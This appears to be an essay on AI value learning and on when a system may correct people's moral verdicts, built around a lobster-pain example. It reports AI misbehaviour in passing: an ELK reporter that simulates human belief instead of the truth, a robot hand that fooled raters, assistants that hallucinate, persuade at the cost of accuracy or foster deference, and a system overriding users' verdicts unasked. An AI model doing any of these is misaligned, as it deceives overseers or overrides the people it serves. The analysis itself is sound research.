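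Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to predict what people would conclude after more thought. About 600 people estimated the probability that political statements were true, first within 30 seconds and then after several more minutes with a search engine. The researchers measured each method's average squared error in predicting the slower answers. A method that always predicted "50 percent" had an error of 0.137. One that knew the correct answers, and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence, had an error of 0.242. So knowing the truth and assuming that people would find it was much worse than knowing nothing. Knowing the truth did help when the method combined it with how people usually respond to true and false statements, which reduced the error to 0.112. (The researchers warn that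 their data have serious limitations, partly because the slow answers were not much better than the fast ones.)

The opposite mistake is to report what people would believe as though it were true. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show. To do this well, it may have to represent things the cameras miss, such as a thief replacing a diamond with a picture of it. Its developers want to know about such things, so they train another component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only when they know the answer themselves.

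The reporter might learn to describe what the system represents as true (a *direct translator*) or to predict what a person watching the video would conclude (a *human simulator*). Both give the same answers whenever the developers can tell what happened, so both do perfectly in training. They differ only when the video would mislead people, which is when the developers most need an accurate answer.

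People make such mistakes about AI systems. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as though it was holding the ball.

Rewarding reporters whose answers depend closely on the system's internal state can fail to discourage human simulators. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible. Its answers then vary with the state but are no more accurate than the person's own guesses.

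The same confusion would make substitution fail. Suppose the component that should supply the accurate credence has learned to predict what people like Ana believe. It would output 0.05, the learner would replace 0.05 with 0.05, and the verdict would stay "permissible" while appearing to have factual support. The learner would also fail to correct Ana's belief if its model of her contained its own information.

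Developers can test for both errors with facts that are well established but widely misunderstood, such as how many estates owe estate tax. The model of a typical voter should give the common wrong answer, and the component that reports the truth should give the right one. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a truthful answer about whether lobsters feel pain. A human simulator could pass by imitating a well-informed official on taxes, but there may be no well-informed person for it to imitate on lobster pain.

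### Deciding what to ask next

The learner may also be unsure what the evidence supports. Suppose it thinks the accurate credence could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, with every value equally likely. The average is still 0.5, and since expected harm is credence times weight, the learner needs only the average to calculate a verdict today. But the range shows how likely it is that a better assessment of the evidence would give the same verdict. Ana switches from "permissible" to "wrong" at a credence of 0.2, so the probability that her informed verdict differs from her present one is

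(0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875

Suppose the learner is also unsure of her weight, and gives a probability of 0.7 to 100 and 0.3 to 30. With a weight of 30 she would switch at 20/30, or about 0.67, and the probability that accurate information changes her verdict would be only 0.29. Combining the two gives

0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.29 ≈ 0.70

If the learner had to answer now, it would say "wrong" and have a 70 percent chance of being right. It can work out how much each possible inquiry would improve that chance:

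| What the learner finds out | Chance of reporting the right informed verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 70% |
| Another of Ana's verdicts on ordinary lobsters | 70% |
| Her weight for pain | 82.5% |
| The accurate credence | 82.5% |
| Both her weight and the accurate credence | 100% |

Asking Ana about a lobster that certainly feels pain would show how much weight she gives to its pain. Another ordinary verdict doesn't help because it can't separate that weight from her credence that lobsters feel pain. If her weight turns out to be 100, the learner reports "wrong" and is right 87.5 percent of the time. If it is 30, the learner reports "permissible" and is right 71 percent of the time. Research on lobsters would help just as much on average, but it could take years, so the learner should ask Ana first.

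The best question depends on the person. Ben's credence makes no difference to his verdict, so the learner should ask him whether his weight depends on a separate belief. The learner can also use the same calculation to decide when to consult people at all. If substitution gives the same verdict across the whole plausible range, asking people again is probably not worth their time. If the probability is close to a half, or a mistake would be serious, the learner should tell them the facts and ask.

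### When people agree for incompatible reasons

A learner that serves many people could treat any verdict they all share as safe to act on. This rule resembles the *Pareto principle* in economics, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the principle is too broad, because people can agree on what to do while their reasons conflict. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*.

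In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions has to decide whether to accept a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing important. At least one group is wrong about what will happen. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge. It gives no reason to refuse either, because the organisation is left with conflicting reasons.

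People can even agree on a voting rule this way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both want a two-thirds majority rule, because each side believes more than two thirds of voters share its view.

Ana and Ben's agreement about lobsters is spurious in Mongin's sense, because Ana doubts that lobsters feel pain, while Ben gives their pain little weight. If the learner polls Ana, Ben and Carla, "permissible" wins by two to one, but if it first works out each person's informed verdict, "wrong" wins by the same margin.

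Always respecting unanimity also causes a formal problem. Suppose that the people and the observer all maximise expected utility, and that the observer must share every preference the people hold unanimously. Mongin describes a theorem showing that if the people differ enough in both beliefs and values, the observer can meet this requirement only by copying one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the requirement, the observer can't meet it at all.

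Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoid this by requiring society to respect unanimous choices only when the choices involve identical beliefs. They prove that society's probabilities are then a weighted combination of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted combination of their utilities. Beliefs and values are pooled separately and meet only at the end. With equal shares for each person, the lobster example gives these results:

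| Group | Average of each person's expected harm | Average credence × average weight | Accurate credence × average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 5: permissible | 0.275 × 55 ≈ 15: permissible | 0.5 × 55 = 27.5: wrong |
| Ana, Ben and Carla | 20: permissible | 0.35 × 70 = 24.5: wrong | 0.5 × 70 = 35: wrong |

Averaging the harms mixes each person's weight with their own mistakes, so Ana's concern for lobsters hardly counts. Pooling beliefs and values separately combines her concern with other people's better information. This can overturn a unanimous verdict. If the benefit were 10, for example, Ana and Ben would both call the act permissible, but their pooled beliefs and values would imply that it is wrong.

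Averaging people's beliefs can also give the wrong answer, as Mongin shows with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Because most of the balls are black, each person expects the other to have drawn black, so someone who drew white says "odd" and someone who drew black says "even". If both say "odd", any average of their probabilities also favours "odd". But both must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even.

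*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the restricted rule can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would give up if they shared what they knew. A planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the rule would already know enough to combine their information properly.

This gives a value learner a reason not to average people's beliefs when it can use the credence the evidence supports. Ana's 0.05 is a mistake, and averaging would only make the mistake smaller. The learner should use the supported credence and pool only the weights. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives a reason to treat the two differently, because tastes cannot be wrong, but if people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one of those beliefs may be mistaken.

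Their own proposal is to respect a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. This test is too weak for the lobster case. If Ana and Ben both had a credence of 0.1, both would still call boiling lobsters permissible, so their agreement would pass. A learner with access to the evidence can apply a stricter test by checking whether the agreement holds at the accurate credence, and Ana and Ben's does not.

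Pooling the weights still requires a moral choice about how to combine them. Averaging makes sense only if Ana's 100 and Ben's 10 are on the same scale, as they are here because everyone values the meal at 20. Averaging also lets one person with very strong feelings outweigh the rest. Two people like Ben and one with a weight of 200 have an average weight of about 73, so the expected harm at the accurate credence is about 37 and the pooled verdict is "wrong". If the three voted with the same accurate information, "permissible" would win.

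## What can go wrong when a system corrects people's verdicts

Once a value learner has inferred that Ana's informed verdict would be "wrong", it can show her what the evidence about lobsters supports and let her reconsider. Or it can act on the corrected verdict without consulting her, for example by refusing to order live lobsters for her kitchen. Ana can catch some of the system's mistakes only if it consults her first.

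### When the system has the facts wrong

A correction replaces the judge's credence with the system's, so it helps only if the system's is more accurate. Carla's credence that lobsters feel pain is 0.5, which is accurate. If the system wrongly puts the chance at 0.05, it will calculate an expected harm of 5 instead of 50, change her verdict from "wrong" to "permissible", and record the mistake as hers.

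Language models are prone to such errors because they often guess when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures this, originally with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It includes a *hallucination rate*:

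incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. The November figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
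| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

A rate of 59 percent means that, of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it answers 59 percent wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the rest. It doesn't mean that 59 percent of all the model's answers are false.

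A value learner needs a measure of how often a model's definite answers are right, which we can estimate for two models. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the rest, or about 5 percent of all questions. So roughly 93 percent of its definite answers were right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model, 79 percent. Its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answered about 12 percent incorrectly, and about 87 percent of its definite answers were right. Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon's definite answers were more reliable.

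These questions are harder than many that a value learner would face, such as how many estates owe estate tax, which anyone can look up. But they have known answers, which questions about capacities often lack. When the answer isn't known, a system can report expert opinion perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose that in 1980 a mother had objected to surgery on her newborn without anaesthesia. A system that had learned the medical opinion of the time might have told her that newborns probably can't feel pain, and so wrongly corrected a sound verdict.

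Correcting only beliefs that conflict with well-established facts is an imperfect safeguard, because the mother's doctors thought their view was well established. Checking the arguments as well as the opinion would have helped, since the argument from newborns' incomplete myelin would have implied that adults feel little pain too.

### A value taken for a mistake

The system may also be right about the facts but wrong about what the judge believes. This can easily happen when it infers from the verdict itself that the judge holds a false belief. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a method of this kind by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer people's beliefs from their choices between gambles, count a difference between those beliefs and the actual frequencies as a "revealed mistake", and work out what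 people would have chosen with the right beliefs.

A puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais shows the danger. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $2.5 million in the second.

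No one who maximises expected utility would choose this way. Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 1 and $2.5 million be worth *U*. The two choices then imply:

first choice: 1 > 0.1*U* + 0.89, so *U* < 1.1

second choice: 0.1*U* > 0.11, so *U* > 1.1

The experimenter has just told these people the probabilities, but a learner could still make their choices fit the theory by supposing that they misjudge them. As Infante and his co-authors point out, someone who had just been told that an outcome has a 1 percent chance would presumably say 1 percent if asked. These people behave as if they had a false belief, but they may just care about certainty in a way the theory doesn't allow for.

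Carla could run into the same problem. Suppose she learns that a particular species of lobster has only a 5 percent chance of feeling pain, and she still says that boiling it alive is wrong. The formula gives an expected harm of 5 against a benefit of 20, so a learner that relies on the formula will infer that she must think the chance is above 20 percent. It will then correct her verdict to "permissible". But she may accept the 5 percent and think that nobody should take even a small chance of causing severe pain for a better dinner.

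To guard against this, the learner should correct a verdict only when it has independent evidence that the person holds a false belief. For example, it can ask Carla how likely she thinks the pain is. If she says 5 percent, the learner should conclude that its formula misdescribes her.

### Knowledge the judge cannot state

A verdict can have a good basis even if the reasons people give for it are false. In the Fijian villages that Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied for *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (2010), custom forbids pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain sea creatures, including sharks and moray eels. Some women said that shark would give the baby rough skin. A value learner would find that this is false, conclude that the prohibition rests on a false premise, and report that eating shark while pregnant is permissible.

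But the forbidden species are the most likely to contain dangerous toxins. The Henrichs estimated that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent while breastfeeding. Women learn the rules from their families and respected older women, so the rules can contain information about poison that nobody who follows them could state.

Protecting every old moral rule for this reason would be too cautious. The Henrichs also found taboos that seem to protect nobody, and people executed supposed witches for generations. It is better to ask whether people who got the matter wrong would have noticed. Someone who eats a toxic fish soon falls ill, so a community can learn from the result even if it misunderstands the cause. Ana's verdict about lobsters hasn't been tested in this way, because nothing happens to cooks who are wrong about lobster pain.

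A learner can look for other harms a rule might prevent before it discards a verdict whose stated reason is false. In Fiji, it could compare illness among women who follow the taboos and women who don't. It should also record that the women would probably still want to avoid poisoning their babies, so once informed, they may still judge breaking the taboos to be wrong, for a reason they have never heard.

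### Changing people while informing them

A conversation that corrects a judge's belief can also change the judge's values, and people may start to take their moral verdicts from the system that is supposed to learn from them. Consultation has these risks even though the judge makes the final decision, which makes it seem safer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead them about whether the forest contains endangered species.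 Or it could say nothing false but pressure them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's authentic values are, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Value judgment distortion potential arises when people delegate moral judgments, and their understanding of their own values, to the AI. In a moderate case, someone regularly asks the assistant for moral judgments, such as whether they are a good person. In a severe case, someone systematically hands over their moral judgment and might say they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance. Another language model rated the conversations, and on a set that people had also rated, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one severity level of theirs.

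| | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none detected |
| Distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The researchers conservatively assume that assistants have a hundred million conversations a day. At that volume, between 10,000 and 76,000 conversations a day would involve severe potential for distorted value judgments. The researchers detected no actual cases, but this is only weakly reassuring. They looked for signs such as regret, and someone who has adopted an assistant's values has no reason to regret it. People may also realise what happened long after the conversation has ended.

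The rates are much higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent in software development. Some assistants gave definitive verdicts on people they had never met, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". A value learner that asks people for moral verdicts would have many conversations of the riskier kind.

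People also seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train a system on such ratings may teach it to encourage people to defer to it. The learner would then collect verdicts the system had supplied, and its predictions of what people value would look more and more accurate.

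Training a system to change people's minds can make its claims less accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing them how to persuade made them up to 27 percent more so. These methods worked largely by getting the models to fill their replies with factual claims, and where they increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy.

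A system can be both persuasive and accurate. In the conversations about conspiracy theories that Thomas Costello and his co-authors studied, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the system as true. But the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues is a reason for developers to be careful about how they measure success. If they reward a system whenever Ana accepts its correction, they are training it to persuade her. They should instead reward it for making accurate statements and for leaving her able to explain the evidence on both sides.

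The learner can also check whether it has changed more than the belief it meant to correct. Before and after telling Ana about lobsters' nerves, it can ask her how large a benefit would justify boiling a rabbit alive. The facts about lobsters give her no reason to change that answer. If her answer rises from 100 to 150, the conversation has probably made her care more about animals' pain in general. She may welcome the change, but the learner shouldn't count it as correcting a mistake.

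### Is there a true preference to recover?

All these safeguards assume that Ana has values of her own that a correction could preserve or distort. Infante and colleagues question a similar assumption in behavioural economics. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without those mistakes. The critics call this *preference purification* and argue that it treats a human being as an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has explained how such an agent would reason or shown that it exists.

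They make the point with Joe, who is in a cafeteria and chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, would look for what Joe would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. So the critics imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but otherwise feels exactly as Joe does. Their argument goes like this:

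1. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. No known rule of reasoning turns these facts into a single ranking, so his reasoning may leave open which is better.
3. Like Joe, he still feels inclined to take whichever is at the front.
4. If neither option is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that inclination.
5. So even someone who makes no mistakes may choose differently when the display changes, and Joe may have no hidden preference for anyone to recover.

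Moral weights could vary in the same way. Suppose Ben gives lobster pain a weight of 10 just after reading a menu and 60 just after walking past a tank of live lobsters. With his credence of 0.5, he would call boiling them permissible in the first case (5 against 20) and wrong in the second (30 against 20). He has no false belief in either case, and no further fact determines which weight is really his.

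The critique has much less force against correcting plain factual errors. Infante and colleagues accept that when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, it may be reasonable to say that a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake. The economist Douglas Bernheim gives another example, in which Norma has been told that a yellow box contains pears and a red box contains apples. She misremembers and picks the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have picked the red one. In a reply to critics of his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden grants that correcting this sort of error may be unobjectionable.

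Bernheim's own approach, which he developed with Antonio Rangel and extended in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016), is meant to limit corrections to errors of this kind. It sets aside choices people made while misunderstanding their options. If the remaining choices still conflict, it draws only the conclusions they all support. Bernheim argues that this requires no inner rational agent, because it counts only mistakes of fact or logic as errors and does not correct people's direct judgments of what matters.

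Suppose Ana's weight also varies with the situation, between 60 and 140. At the accurate credence of 0.5, her expected harm is between 30 and 70, so her informed verdict is "wrong" in every situation. A value learner can therefore correct her false belief without finding a single true weight. For Ben, the range is 5 to 30, so the learner should report that he has no settled verdict.

Sugden thinks even mistakes of fact can be hard to identify. In an experiment by Bernheim and others, people said how much an investment was worth to them. In one version they saw the final payout, and in another only an equivalent rate of interest. If people who didn't understand compound interest gave different answers to the two versions, the researchers treated the answer about the payout as the better guide to what they wanted. Sugden objects that the payout and the rate are equally correct descriptions,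 and that someone untrained in finance may not form any belief about the payout when she sees a rate, in which case the researchers would be correcting a belief she never had.

A learner could often find out whether someone holds a false belief by asking. If Norma thinks that $100 at 7 percent a year grows to about $310 in 30 years, she is wrong, because compound interest makes it about $761. If she has no idea, she lacks a fact but has no false belief to replace. Sugden is right that researchers can't infer what she believes from her not knowing the formula, but that seems to be a reason to measure beliefs directly rather than give up on correcting them.

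Other replies defend more ambitious kinds of purification. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can withstand the criticism if we rethink why it respects people's preferences. As Sugden reports her view, a person's latent preferences are those they would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests, without changing the fundamental ones. Sugden answers that people's sense of what matters to them may depend on momentary cues as much as their choice of cake does. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require perfect reasoning inside the person. In Sugden's paraphrase, Sunstein replies that people's errors are so obvious, and the stakes so high, that conceptual problems shouldn't hold anyone back.

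Obviousness is a poor guide in moral disputes, where each side often finds the other's error obvious, though Sunstein's impatience is understandable in cases like the energy tariffs. Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of such models, which they call *regularisation*. An economist can fit consistent preferences to someone's inconsistent answers because a model requires them, without claiming to have found what the person really wants. A value learner could likewise report only that a weight of about 100 fits Ana's answers best. It would then have less reason to dismiss her when she disagrees with the model's predictions.

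### Correcting citizens without their consent

Even if the system is right about the facts and about people's values, citizens can object that nobody gave it permission to replace their verdicts. Suppose most voters in a city want to allow restaurants to boil lobsters alive, but an official bans the practice because a system has worked out that the voters would oppose it if they were better informed. The voters might all be mistaken, but the official would still be acting on a decision they didn't make.

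Sugden thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, who can authorise officials to act for them, rather than to an imaginary benevolent planner. He compares this to pension advice. An adviser can say that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without judging whether the client should later spend it on a cruise or leave it to a home for stray dogs. He also warns that it is elitist to respect people's attitudes only if they meet a theorist's standard of rationality.

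Justice Marshall was willing to discount death penalty laws that elected legislatures had just passed, on the grounds that the public was uninformed. A supporter of those laws could fairly ask who decides when the public knows enough for its votes to count. If the system that corrects voters also makes that decision, voters cannot overrule it.

However, Sugden's pension example concerns a choice that mainly affects the person who makes it, while moral verdicts often affect someone else. If a hospital in 1990 had known how strongly newborns react to surgery, but had let surgeons keep withholding pain relief out of respect for the surgeons' judgment, it would have wronged the newborns. They had never agreed to let the surgeons' false belief determine how much pain they would suffer. A decision-maker that knows a verdict rests on an error and acts on it anyway is partly responsible for the result.

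Both arguments seem right, and they apply to different decisions. The objection about consent is strongest when the system would force people to live by a verdict they reject, and the argument about third parties when the error is clear, the harm is serious and the victims have no say. Citizens can reduce the conflict by agreeing to a procedure in advance. They might let an agency correct named kinds of factual error if it publishes each correction and anyone can challenge it. This wouldn't satisfy a citizen who rejects the procedure, and lobsters and newborns can't take part in the agreement.

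### When to correct

A simple rule can help the learner decide whether to act on a corrected verdict without asking. Let *q* be the probability that the original verdict rests on a false premise. Let *G* be the gain from correcting a verdict that does, and *L* the loss from overriding one that doesn't. The learner should correct only if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

which is the same as *q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*). If *G* is 1 and *L* is 4, so that overriding a genuine value is four times as bad as leaving an error in place, *q* must be above 4/5, or 0.8.

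This standard is harder to meet than it looks because several things have to be true at once. Suppose the learner is 90 percent sure that it has the facts right and 85 percent sure that, if so, the verdict depends on the person's mistake. Then *q* is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, so the learner should not correct the verdict, even though each probability is above 0.8.

The learner's earlier estimate for Ana, 0.70, is also too low. Once her weight for pain is known to be 100, the probability rises to 0.875, which is high enough.

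The rule also shows how valuable it is to ask. Suppose that telling Ana the facts and asking for her verdict costs 0.1 in time and trouble, and reliably reveals whether she was mistaken. At *q* = 0.7, the three options have these expected values:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Correct without asking | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 |
| Leave the verdict alone | 0 |
| Tell her the facts and ask | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

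With these numbers, asking is the best option whenever *q* is between 0.1 and 0.975. Correcting a verdict without asking would make sense only if the learner was almost certain, or if asking was impossible or much more burdensome.

Choosing *G* and *L* is the hard part. Someone who puts more weight on the lobsters might set *G* at 2, which lowers the threshold to about 0.67, and the learner could then correct Ana's verdict at 0.70. Someone who cares more about consent might set *L* at 9, which raises the threshold to 0.9. These are moral judgments, so developers who choose the numbers are partly deciding the dispute. They should at least publish the numbers, so that people who disagree can see how much difference the choice makes.

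### Comparing the safeguards

Four safeguards can make a mistaken correction less likely or less harmful, and each has a different weakness.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both the original and the corrected verdict | The system's facts turn out to be wrong | The system has to act now, and the two verdicts conflict |
| Ask the judge to endorse the correction | The system has mistaken a value for an error | The judge rejects good evidence, or agrees only because the system is persuasive |
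| Correct only beliefs that conflict with well-established facts | The system guesses, or the evidence is disputed | Experts share a mistake |
| Put off irreversible acts | A better assessment is likely to arrive soon | Waiting does serious harm |

Keeping both the original and corrected verdicts takes little storage, and there seems to be no good reason not to do it. The learner should also store the belief it replaced and the evidence it used. If biologists later conclude that the accurate credence for lobsters is 0.1, the learner can find every verdict that depended on 0.5 and recalculate it. A system that kept only the corrected verdicts would have lost what people originally said.

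Requiring people to endorse a correction gives the best protection against misreading their values, but it also lets people with a motive to refuse block the correction. The motivated Ana would probably reject it, and so might a surgeon who had operated on hundreds of babies without anaesthesia. A refusal should stop the system from claiming to speak for the person, but it doesn't necessarily oblige others to act on the person's original verdict, especially when someone else would bear the harm.

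A system that limits its corrections to well-established facts can still correct Ana in the lobster case. An accurate credence of 0.5 means that nobody knows whether lobsters feel pain, but the system can tell her that the evidence doesn't justify being 95 percent sure they feel nothing. This is a much safer claim than saying that they do feel pain. The system doesn't need an exact figure, because her verdict changes at any credence above 0.2 that lobsters feel pain.

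A system that puts off irreversible acts has to be careful about which act can't be undone. If it keeps Ana's original verdict while it waits for better evidence, her kitchen goes on boiling lobsters alive, which is irreversible for the lobsters. The system can easily avoid this because her original verdict was that boiling them alive is permissible, not that it is required. If the kitchen kills lobsters before cooking them, it acts consistently with both the original verdict and the corrected one, though it gives up any benefit of boiling them alive. Correcting a verdict from "wrong" to "permissible" would be riskier, because the system would then allow something the judge had ruled out.
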